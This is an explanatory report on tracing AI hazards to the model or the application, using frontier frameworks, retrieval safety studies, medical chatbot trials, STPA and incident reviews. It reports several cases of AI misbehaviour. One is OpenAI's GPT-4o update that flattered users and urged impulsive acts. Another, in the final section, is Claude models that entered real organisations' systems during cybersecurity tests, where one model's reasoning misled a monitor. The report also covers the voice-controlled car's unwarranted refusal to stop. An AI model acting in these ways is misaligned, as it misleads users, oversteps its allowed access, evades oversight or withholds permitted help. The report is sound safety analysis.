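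Under these policies, developers use benchmarks and red teams to test whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The results determine which safeguards the model needs and whether the company may release it. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. A model that reaches one may pose heightened risk unless the company adds protection. OpenAI's framework that year covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy.

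McDermid and colleagues point out that these categories are not hazards or failure modes in the engineering sense. They compare the categories to what aviation engineers call particular risks, such as an engine bursting and cutting power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. The consequences can be enormous, but nobody can assess the risk or benefit of a capability such as autonomy without knowing the application.

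Some capabilities are worth rating without knowing the application. If evaluators show that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon in any realistic setting, integrators don't have to repeat the analysis. Safety researchers call this kind of reasoning an inability argument. It is valuable because it covers uses that nobody has thought of yet, but it needs strong evidence, and an application can weaken it by adding tools or documents that give the model new abilities.

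The argument does not help with ordinary product hazards. The model that gave the mother an adult dose needed only the ability to summarise a leaflet, which is not a dangerous capability. A more capable model might ask for the child's age, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

The frameworks are also vague about how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its tolerance for risk, because the policies often use words such as "severe" without a way to measure severity. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously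 unknown risks, and concentrated on categories they had chosen in advance.

Low scores are partly to be expected in a young field. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could improve without inventing new practices. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether commitments appeared in writing, not how good they were or whether companies kept them. Several policies have changed over time, and some commitments have weakened.

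Developers also test models for less catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) covers tests of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, for example when someone asks about the right dose of a drug. The central question is "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" In the pharmacy's assistant, however, the input includes an adult leaflet and the chain's instructions. Experiments are needed to find out whether a result from one input carries over to another.

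The same test result can also be acceptable in one product and alarming in another. McDermid and colleagues note that in some evaluations, tens of percent of attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training have succeeded. Safety engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure per million operations. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a successful trick may do no harm in an application that only suggests film titles. An evaluator needs context about the application to judge whether the trick matters, and upstream tests mostly leave that context out.

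### How the frameworks compare with automotive practice

| | Car makers | ARIA | Singapore's guidance | Xia and Zhu | Frontier safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard analysis** | Start from dangerous behaviour of the whole car | NIST selects scenarios that represent broad risks | Evaluators list failures and consequences for the application | Include risk assessment, but give no detailed method | Mostly use preset categories of severe risk |
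| **Stated operating conditions** | Define the roads, speeds and weather the evidence covers | Define a scenario and what to provide or withhold | Base tests on the domain, task and users | Consider context in system evaluation | Mostly set aside the particular use |
| **Acceptance criteria** | Set limits on the remaining risk | Set none | Repair unacceptable failures; compare the rest with a reference | Refer to outside benchmarks and standards | Set capability thresholds, often in vague terms |
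| **Assumptions passed to integrators** | Use safety manuals and interface agreements | Provide no equivalent | Provide no equivalent | Name the roles, but not what passes between them | Concentrate on the developer's own measures |
| **Assignment of causes** | Separate malfunctions from functional insufficiencies and trace them to parts | Group results by level of testing | Test components and read logs after poor results | Separate component and system evaluations | Rate what a model can do, not why a product fails |

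The automotive column describes the standards' requirements, which companies do not always meet, as the Uber crash in Tempe showed. The comparison is also unfair to ARIA in one respect, because NIST designed it to develop measurement methods, not to approve products.

The widest gap is that none of these AI frameworks describes an equivalent of the camera supplier's safety manual, in which a model's provider would tell integrators what conditions the model's safety results depend on. Some providers may publish this information anyway, but an integrator could follow Singapore's guidance closely without asking for it.

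### Why layers of testing are not layers of cause

At all three of ARIA's levels, testers use the complete application, and only the source of the questions changes. In "model testing," the questions come from a fixed script. Readers therefore can't tell from the level alone whether a problem lies in the model or in the way people use the product.

Other frameworks use their layers differently. Each of Weidinger and colleagues' layers takes in more of the surroundings than the last, while Xia and Zhu's levels separate the parts from the whole. The Center for Global Development's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* introduces case studies for a playbook whose users check whether a tool works, whether people engage with it and whether it improves their lives. The first of four levels in *About this playbook* is titled "Models Evaluation", but its question is whether the AI system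 performs as intended.

The four pharmacy examples show how misleading the labels can be. Suppose the chain puts its assistant through an ARIA-style evaluation:

- The wrong leaflet could appear in model testing, when a scripted question about one medicine brings up another. The bug is in the retrieval code, not the model.
- The confused drug names could go unnoticed until field testing, when a customer misspells a name. This weakness is in the model.
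- The child's dose could appear at any level where someone happens to ask as a parent. Its cause is the chain's specification.
- The garbled answer could appear at any level too, or at none if the provider's servers work properly that week.

CoRIx's measurement tree has the same limitation, although it resembles the fault trees that engineers use to find causes. In fault tree analysis, as McDermid and colleagues explain, engineers start with a hazard and work down to the component failures that could combine to produce it. For the child's dose, the branches might be that the collection has no children's leaflet, that the model does not ask for an age and that the screen does not prompt for one. A person can change each of these. A CoRIx tree instead branches into levels of testing, then annotators and users, and finally individual answers, so it shows where a score came from but not which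 part of the application to repair.

The levels are more useful for finding triggering conditions. A dangerous answer that only red teamers can produce probably takes a determined user to trigger, but if field testers run into it while planning dinner, ordinary use is enough and the integrator can expect it to happen often. This helps the integrator estimate exposure, as car makers do for driving situations. To decide between rewriting the instructions, correcting the leaflet collection and asking the provider for a better model, the integrator has to examine what each part received and produced, or change one part and rerun the same question.

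## Does a safe model make a safe application?

Researchers can test whether a problem lies in a model or in the product around it by keeping the model the same, changing something else and repeating the questions. Several teams have done this since 2025, and their results bear on an older dispute about whether it makes sense to call a model safe.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use the model. Their essay is mainly about misuse. A model has to decide whether to help based on the text it receives, and an attacker can leave out whatever would reveal the plan. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, and that red teams should focus on warning early of what attackers will soon be able to do.

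In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the application or its surroundings. He thinks choosing between them takes judgement in each case, and that blanket statements don't help.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think red teaming or safety training is useless, and they accept that a model should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Their main claim is that tests of a model alone can't establish safety, while O'Keefe's is about where to put safeguards. A safeguard inside a model can be worth having even if it doesn't guarantee that the finished product is safe.

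### Phishing emails and pathogens

A phishing email often looks like ordinary office mail. It might mention a deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the model that writes the email. The model would have to refuse to write emails, including legitimate marketing, to guarantee that it never helped a phisher. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely on email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. Their argument works well here because, although a model can refuse a user who announces a fraud, few fraudsters need to announce it.

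They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They write that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing the organism and spreading it. Most questions an attacker would ask along the way are about general biology, so only refusing to help with any bioengineering would guarantee that a model did not assist.

A perfect safeguard inside the model is out of reach, but a partial one could still prevent a catastrophe. A refusal the provider trains into the model carries over to every application built on it, including those whose integrators never considered biological risks. The claim that a model adds little to what an attacker can find online was about models from early 2024, and later ones are far more capable.

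Much of the disagreement comes down to what refusals cost. Suppose that a fraction *p* of requests of some type would lead to harm, that refusing a harmful request prevents harm *H*, and that refusing a harmless one loses a benefit *B*. Refusing every request of that type is worthwhile if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

For office emails, *p* is small and *H* is usually moderate, so a blanket refusal would do more harm than good. For detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, *p* may be one in a million, but *H* could be thousands of deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to sexual images of real people. A model can't tell whether the person consented, but they consider it reasonable for the model to refuse to generate any nudes, because users lose much less than they would if it refused to write emails.

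All three quantities can change with the application. A tool for vetted vaccine researchers has a lower *p* and a higher *B* than a public chatbot, so its integrator may have good reason to want the same model to refuse different requests.

The misuse argument applies less well to the child's dose. A phisher hides the context, but the mother would readily give her daughter's age if the assistant asked. Narayanan and Kapoor put overreliance on flawed medical advice outside the scope of their essay, and say that studying models makes sense for such harms. It does for the confused drug names, which the provider can correct for everyone. For the child's dose, it matters more whether the application gets the child's age from the user.

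### Retrieval can make a model's answers less safe

Many integrators connect a model to a document collection so that it answers from reliable sources. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether this also makes the answers safer. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. A separate model judged whether each answer was safe.

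Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers with retrieval. Meta's Llama-3-8B went from 0.3 percent unsafe answers to 9.2 percent. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | With safe documents | With at least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
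| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe documents made things worse, but only 5.3 percent of the questions brought any up. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate is therefore

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

The first term accounts for more than four-fifths of the total, so most of the unsafe answers followed documents that the judges considered safe. In some of these answers, the model used harmless material for a harmful purpose. For example, it used an article on countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In others, it added dangerous details from its own training, despite instructions to use only the documents.

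An and colleagues suspect that safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse direct questions, and that a request to summarise sources looks like a different task. They didn't test this explanation directly. They also changed the instructions when they added the documents, so retrieval may not cause the whole effect.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separated some of the possible causes by asking five open models 346 harmful questions in four conditions and measuring how often the models gave the correct harmful answer.

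| Model | No documents | Documents contain the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |

Every model became much more dangerous when the documents contained the answer, even though the documents came from Wikipedia. Unrelated documents made every model safer, so a long prompt alone does not cause the problem.

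Documents on the same topic had mixed effects. By the ratings of three automated judges, the rates of harmful answers from Gemma, Llama and Ministral fell back to roughly their original levels or below, and Phi's rose slightly. Only Qwen became clearly more harmful. In one case it wrote that the documents lacked the information, then listed steps anyway. The earlier finding about safe documents therefore seems to depend heavily on the model. These results come from a single run on fairly small models, and the judges often disagreed.

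The tests with unrelated documents also show how testers can misread a refusal. Without documents, Phi declined a question about causing fatal car accidents because the request was harmful. When given gardening articles, it declined because the articles didn't cover the subject. Both replies count as refusals, but the second may disappear once the integrator adds more documents.

### Search tools, stored experience and fine-tuning

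*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with progressively wider access to information. The models refused an average of 97 percent of one set of harmful requests when they worked alone, 80 percent when they could search Wikipedia and 78 percent when they could search the web.

The researchers then added instructions to consider ethical and legal problems before searching and to check the answer afterwards. The average refusal rate rose to 85 percent with Wikipedia and 86 percent with the web. Yu and colleagues rightly conclude that such instructions fail to prevent the decline, but in this test the instructions reversed between a third and a half of it. With Wikipedia access, however, adding the instructions lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate from 85 to 76 percent.

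An agent's own history can have a similar effect. Some agents save records of how they completed earlier tasks and retrieve them for new ones. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes cases in which harmless records turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For example, a routine for lighting something in a household can be harmless in one task and dangerous in the next. Because the records focus on completing tasks, they can override the model's caution. An integrator's test results from an agent's first day could therefore no longer apply a month later, even though nobody has changed the model or the instructions.

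Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes a model's parameters. Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, the result is strictly a different model, so the provider's test results don't automatically apply to it. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on seemingly harmless data can compromise its safety. The models in that paper are now old, but an integrator who fine-tunes a model on customer emails would be unwise to assume that it still refuses the requests it refused before.

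### Rankings carry over better than rates

The same experiments contain evidence for O'Keefe's side. In An and colleagues' tests, models that were safer without retrieved documents were mostly safer with them too. The rank correlation between the two conditions is about 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. Many of the questions that produced unsafe answers without retrieval also did so with it.

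Choosing a better model could make a large difference. Given the same documents, about 13 percent of GPT-4o's answers were unsafe, compared with about 1 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Few integrators could expect that large a reduction from rewriting their instructions.

A model's rate of unsafe answers without retrieval was a poor guide to its rate with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B both gave unsafe answers 0.3 percent of the time without documents, but with retrieval Llama gave about nine times as many. An integrator comparing those first rates would have had no reason to prefer either model. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also found that Phi and Llama were the two safest models both with and without retrieval, but that Qwen went from third safest to least safe when the documents were relevant.

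A model can also score well on safety because it lacks ability. Gemma-7B seemed to stay safe with retrieval, but it also refused 22 percent of harmless questions and answered only 42.5 percent of them correctly. An and colleagues call its safety deceptive. A later version that read documents better could lose this apparent safety.

So the pharmacy chain could reasonably use published safety tests to shortlist models. It would then have to test each one with the chain's own leaflets and instructions to estimate how often the assistant would give a dangerous answer.

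### What happens when people use the model

In those experiments, the questions came from prepared test sets. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied what happens when members of the public ask the questions. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain (Reuters, 2026). Participants had to work out what was wrong and what to do about it.

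The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ (Science News, *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*). All three date from spring 2024. When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named the right condition in 94.9 percent of cases. Among the 1,298 participants, those who used the same models named it in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, according to the summary in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026). About 44 percent chose the right action (Science News). The control group, which used internet search engines, did just as well (Daily Sabah, *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*).

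The models had the knowledge, but much of it was lost in the conversation. A participant could leave out an important symptom, or get a correct answer and not recognise it among other suggestions. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, said in a University of Oxford statement (2026) that standardised tests alone cannot show whether such systems are safe for the public.

However, the participants were acting out written cases and may have described symptoms differently from people who really had them. The trial also can't show how large the gap would be with newer models, which may ask better questions.

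The closest later study involved real symptoms, though it was not a replication. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four asked for more information before settling on a diagnosis. Among users who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the four interviewing versions were on average 27.57 percent more accurate than the user-led one. The right diagnosis was among the top five suggestions 77.5 percent of the time for the two versions that followed standard medical questions, and 72.1 percent of the time for the two that chose their own questions.

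Breda and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, measured what the assistant suggested, while the Oxford team measured what people concluded, so their figures are not directly comparable. But the comparison between versions is strong evidence that instructions can recover some of the performance lost with a passive chatbot.

### Telling the model to ask first

Hua and colleagues tested a similar change on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. They wrote four cases that open with a vague message, such as one from a patient who is vomiting and blames food poisoning. Later messages reveal that this patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection. They ran every case twice on each model, once without instructions and once with a short instruction to ask about age, severity and danger signs before giving advice.

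| Behaviour | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice before learning anything more | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions relevant to urgency in the first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Corrected a dangerous plan once the patient mentioned it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The instruction reliably changed the order of the conversation, but not always its content. In the vomiting case, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medicines in its first reply, even with the instruction. Without any instruction, the models corrected nearly all the dangerous plans, and all three gave urgent warnings and asked questions when a patient opened with chest pain.

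The test is small, with one run per case and model, and the researchers mostly scored the behaviours that their instruction asked for. Even so, it suggests a simple partial fix for the problem of the child's dose. The pharmacy chain could instruct its assistant to find out who will take the medicine before giving a dose, and then test whether it does.

Detailed instructions can make a model more useful without affecting its safety, at least in a fairly low-risk task. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared three chatbots that used Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had minimal instructions, and the other two guided patients through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians who didn't know the study's design reviewed 272 completed conversations and judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2 percent of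 the guided ones, compared with 50.6 percent of the others. They rated medical safety similarly high in both groups.

Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with the clinicians', so an integrator who collected only one kind would miss much of what the other measures.

Small changes in a test's format can affect results as much as changes in the application. An earlier study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, found that in more than half of emergencies it recommended care within a day or two instead of a visit to an emergency department. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reused that study's cases to test six leading models. It varied whether the cases kept their original wording or were reworded to sound like a patient, and whether the model chose a lettered option or answered freely. Overall accuracy varied little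 with format, from 78.7 to 84.4 percent, but on the four clearest emergencies, the share of answers that recommended too little urgency ranged from 16.7 to 50 percent.

### A voice-controlled car

Feakins and colleagues tested four models in the same application, Talk2Drive, an open-source program that lets a driver control a car by voice. Whisper speech recognition software turns the driver's words into text, a language model picks an action, and the program runs the matching command. For each model, the researchers spoke 30 commands in a test environment under favourable conditions, with ten each for motorways, intersections and parking.

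| Model | Average response time | Slowest response | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model only) | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 55 metres in GPT-3.5's average response time and more than 3 kilometres in Gemini's slowest. Gemini worked through reasoning steps before answering, which often helps with difficult problems but is too slow for a driver who wants to change lanes now.

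The last column compares each model with simple keyword rules that could be wrong, so it doesn't measure correctness. For "Please speed up", the rules produced a lane change to the left, and all four models got credit for doing the same. When the driver said that the vehicle in front was weird, GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed instead of changing lanes, which counted against it but may well have been more sensible.

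At an intersection, the driver said "Stop here please." GPT-3.5 replied that it could not assist with the request. The other three models chose to stop. The refusal was mainly a fault in the model, since the other models had the same instructions and Whisper had transcribed the words correctly. But the program around it had no fallback. The keyword rules recognised the command, so an integrator could have used them to handle every request to stop without a language model.

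The transcription errors came from the rest of the pipeline. In Claude's run, Whisper returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the system still chose a lane change, to the left. Claude could have declined to act on an empty message, but the program should not have sent it one. The researchers spoke the commands again for each model, so the models sometimes received different text. Claude's lane change is therefore weak evidence of how well it would have understood the sentence. Replaying one set of recordings for every model would have made the comparison fairer.

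Response time depends on both the model and the application. The provider determines how fast the model runs, and the integrator decides whether to use a slow reasoning model to control a car.

Thirty commands are too few to give a reliable failure rate. For a model that refused one of the 30, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true refusal rate runs from about 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 6. Even the models that never refused could have a refusal rate of nearly 10 percent. To show that fewer than one command in a million fails, a company would need to test about 3 million representative commands without a failure. The 30 commands were also not representative, because the researchers chose them to cover different situations rather than to match how often drivers say such things.

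Feakins and colleagues offer the results only as proof that these failures can happen. That is enough to refute a claim that the car always stops when told to. Replacing GPT-3.5, the program's default model, would probably have prevented this particular refusal, but all three newer models were slower on average.

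## How can a hazard be traced to the model, the application or their combination?

The voice-controlled car that did not stop had a weak model and no fallback in the program around it. Many hazards similarly have causes in both the model and the surrounding program. Engineers can look for these causes before release by analysing how the parts of an application control one another. After an incident, they can replay it, changing one part at a time.

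### Unsafe commands from working parts

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed although none of its parts had failed. Its software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected using sensitive sensors in the legs. These sensors were expected to produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

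System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such causes in advance. It describes a system as a set of controllers, which can be people, companies or programs. Each controller issues commands, called control actions, and receives feedback. It chooses commands using a process model, which is its information about the state of what it controls. In Thomas's (2024) diagram of the lander, false feedback changed the computer's process model to "on the ground", and the computer then issued a command that would have been correct after a real landing.

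An STPA has four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and turn each hazard into a constraint on the system.
2. They draw the control structure, including the feedback that each controller receives.
3. They go through the control actions and ask when each would be unsafe.
4. They work out why an unsafe control action might occur. These explanations are called loss scenarios.

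For the pharmacy chain's assistant, one loss is an injury from a wrong dose. The hazard is that the assistant displays a dose that is unsafe for the person who will take it. The chain controls the assistant through its instructions, leaflets and choice of model, and the assistant's main control action is to display a dose. In STPA, a control action can be unsafe in four standard ways.

| How the action is unsafe | Example for "give a dose" |
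|---|---|
| Missing when someone needs it | The assistant withholds the daily limit from a man who is about to take more tablets |
| Given when it is dangerous | The assistant gives an adult dose for a four-year-old |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant gives the dose first and asks about age afterwards |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The answer breaks off before the daily limit |

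The second row covers the child's dose. Its loss scenarios include the missing children's leaflet and the missing question about age. Another is a lack of feedback, since a mother who receives a clear answer has no reason to complain and the chain therefore gets no warning from its customers. The analysts can find all these scenarios without first deciding whether the model or the application is at fault, and each suggests a different repair. The first row guards against the easy but harmful repair of refusing every question about doses.

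People have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most capable AI systems. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried it on the safeguards around an AI agent and found that it can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

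*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) analyses the hazards of an assistant that recommends hiking trails. The assistant runs inside ChatGPT, takes its data from a trail website and has few safeguards beyond its instructions. With GPT-4o's help, the researchers listed 20 groups with a stake in the product, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. Some of the hazards, such as poor personalisation, had little to do with safety, but one was that the assistant might recommend trails in dangerous conditions.

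Hong and colleagues also treated changing the model version or instructions as a control action. This action is unsafe if data scientists take it too early, for example because they trust a new version's improvements without checking how it works with the trail website. Their analysis also showed that their own design included a monitoring dashboard but no procedure to ensure that anyone looked at it. They illustrated the method but did not test whether it prevents incidents.

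A new model can make existing safeguards inadequate even if they haven't changed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) therefore includes the constraint that safeguards must always match the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. The control structure also needs to include tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that applications often add a tool's output to the text the model works from, where it can influence all later reasoning.

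STPA produces scenarios but not their probabilities, and analysts can leave something out of the control structure. After an incident, engineers need measurements to find out which scenario occurred.

### Logs and replay

Engineers usually begin with the logs, where they look for the earliest wrong entry. For the pharmacy's assistant, a useful log contains the customer's message, the instructions, the retrieved leaflet, the model's version and settings, its raw answer, the filter's decision and the text on the screen.

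In the case of the wrong leaflet, that entry is the retrieved document. In the case of the child's dose, every entry meets its specification, which suggests that the specification has a gap. The confused drug names and the garbled answer are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the leaflet is right and the raw answer is wrong. Repeating the question helps, because a weakness in the model will usually recur, while a server fault may disappear when the request reaches another machine.

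To replay an incident, engineers rerun the application on the recorded inputs, including the conversation history and any stored memory. They should also supply the tool outputs from the original run, because a live search might return something different. A language model's output is usually partly random, so engineers have to run each replay many times.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a spring 2026 investigation that used several of these methods. Users had complained that Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, was getting worse. The service that gives other companies access to the same models was unaffected, which suggested that the fault was in the application.

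There were three causes, of which only one, a bug, was clearly a malfunction. The bug made the application discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions, when it should have done so only once. Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. A new instruction to keep answers short, combined with other changes to the instructions, had reduced the quality of the code.

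Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Engineers assessed the system prompt by removing lines and measuring the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for two models, although weeks of testing before release had shown no decline.

### Swapping one part at a time

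Suppose the pharmacy chain changes its model and its retrieval software in the same month, and dangerous answers become much more common. The old application gave the model the whole leaflet. To save money, the new one supplies only the passage that best matches the question. The old model asked who the patient was if a passage left this unclear, but the new model answers from whatever it receives. Engineers put the same questions to all four combinations and get these invented rates of harmful answers:

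| | Old application | New application |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| **New model** | 0.3% | 4.0% |

Each change does little harm alone. The old model responds to the short passages with a question, and the new model still receives the warning about children if it is given the whole leaflet. When the new model is given only the short passages, the warning is missing and the model does not respond with a question.

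The new model alone adds 0.2 percentage points, and the new application alone adds 0.1. If these effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 0.4 percent. It is actually 3.6 points higher, and statisticians call this excess the interaction:

4.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 3.6

An investigator who swaps only one part will draw the wrong conclusion. Restoring the old model cuts the rate of harm from 4.0 to 0.2 percent, so the new model seems to have caused almost all of it. But restoring the old application instead cuts the rate to 0.3 percent, so the new application seems just as responsible.

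The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, treats the two changes equally by averaging what each one adds when it is made first and when it is made second.

| Order of the changes | Added by the model | Added by the application |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 0.2 points | 3.7 points |
| Application first | 3.8 points | 0.1 points |
| **Average** | **2.0 points** | **1.9 points** |

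The two averages add up to the total increase of 3.9 points.

Real measurements would be noisier. With 1,000 questions per combination, the engineers should expect about 1, 2, 3 and 40 harmful answers. That would show that the new combination is much worse, but it would not be enough to tell the other three apart. Reliably distinguishing 0.1 percent from 0.3 percent would take roughly 8,000 questions per combination. The comparison also requires the old model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

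### Why the shares do not measure blame

The calculation does not account for what either company knew or promised. The model's share would be 2.0 points whether the provider warned its customers that the new model asks fewer questions or changed the model without telling anyone, but legal blame could depend heavily on which of these happened.

The shares also depend on how the engineers count the changes. Suppose the new application contained two changes, shorter passages and the removal of a standard warning, and the extra harm appeared only when both were combined with the new model. The engineers would then divide the 3.6 points equally among three changes. The model's share would fall from 2.0 to 1.4 points, although the assistant behaved as before.

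Thomas (2015) warns against looking for a single root cause. People who find one tend to fix the symptom and leave the process that produced it, so the same kind of accident happens again. In the pharmacy example, undoing either change removes more than 90% of the harm. The pharmacy chain could first undo whichever change is quicker to reverse, then find out why nobody had tested the two together.

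### Anthropic's serving bugs

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models noticed that answers had become worse or less consistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the three causes Anthropic found. One bug misrouted requests, affecting 16 percent of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A configuration error on some servers corrupted the models' output. The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip.

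These were provider malfunctions, like the garbled answer from the pharmacy's assistant. An integrator could have replaced every part of its own application without finding the problem. Sending the same questions to the same model at different times would have been more useful, but the bugs were intermittent and overlapped. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of hardware, and each bug had different symptoms on different platforms.

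According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), one bug began on 5 August, but the company did not open an incident until early September. On 12 September, it found that a bug it had already fixed had also affected another model. An integrator's test results from July would have been out of date throughout this period, even though the model's name and parameters had not changed.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and better tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing privacy. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, criticised the apparent lack of unit tests. His criticism is partly justified for malfunctions like the compiler bug, because a unit test can check directly whether a calculation is correct, while an evaluation can detect the error only if it makes the answers noticeably worse.

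### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively agreeable. In ChatGPT, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem mainly to training.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. If so, this was an interaction like the one in the pharmacy example, but inside the model.

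Swapping parts in training takes a lot of compute because every combination requires another training run. Three changes make eight combinations, and ten make 1,024. OpenAI did not report retraining the model with each change left out, so its explanation is plausible but unproven. It had tested the combined model before release, though not specifically for flattery. The standard evaluations and a small trial with users looked good, and the company released the model even though some expert testers felt something was slightly off.

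OpenAI first reduced ChatGPT's flattery by changing the system prompt, and then spent about a day restoring the earlier model. The prompt is part of the application, but this improvement doesn't show that the application caused the flattery, because a prompt can suppress behaviour that comes from training. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

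OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages flattery, so the model's flattery departed from the specification. But OpenAI identified no software fault, and the training apparently produced the behaviour that the combined reward signals favoured. Even a clear specification therefore doesn't settle what kind of cause this was.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity exercises that an outside partner had built. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems belonged to the exercise.

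Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It then considered them closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on those statements. The reasoning of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50 percent when the reasoning was removed.

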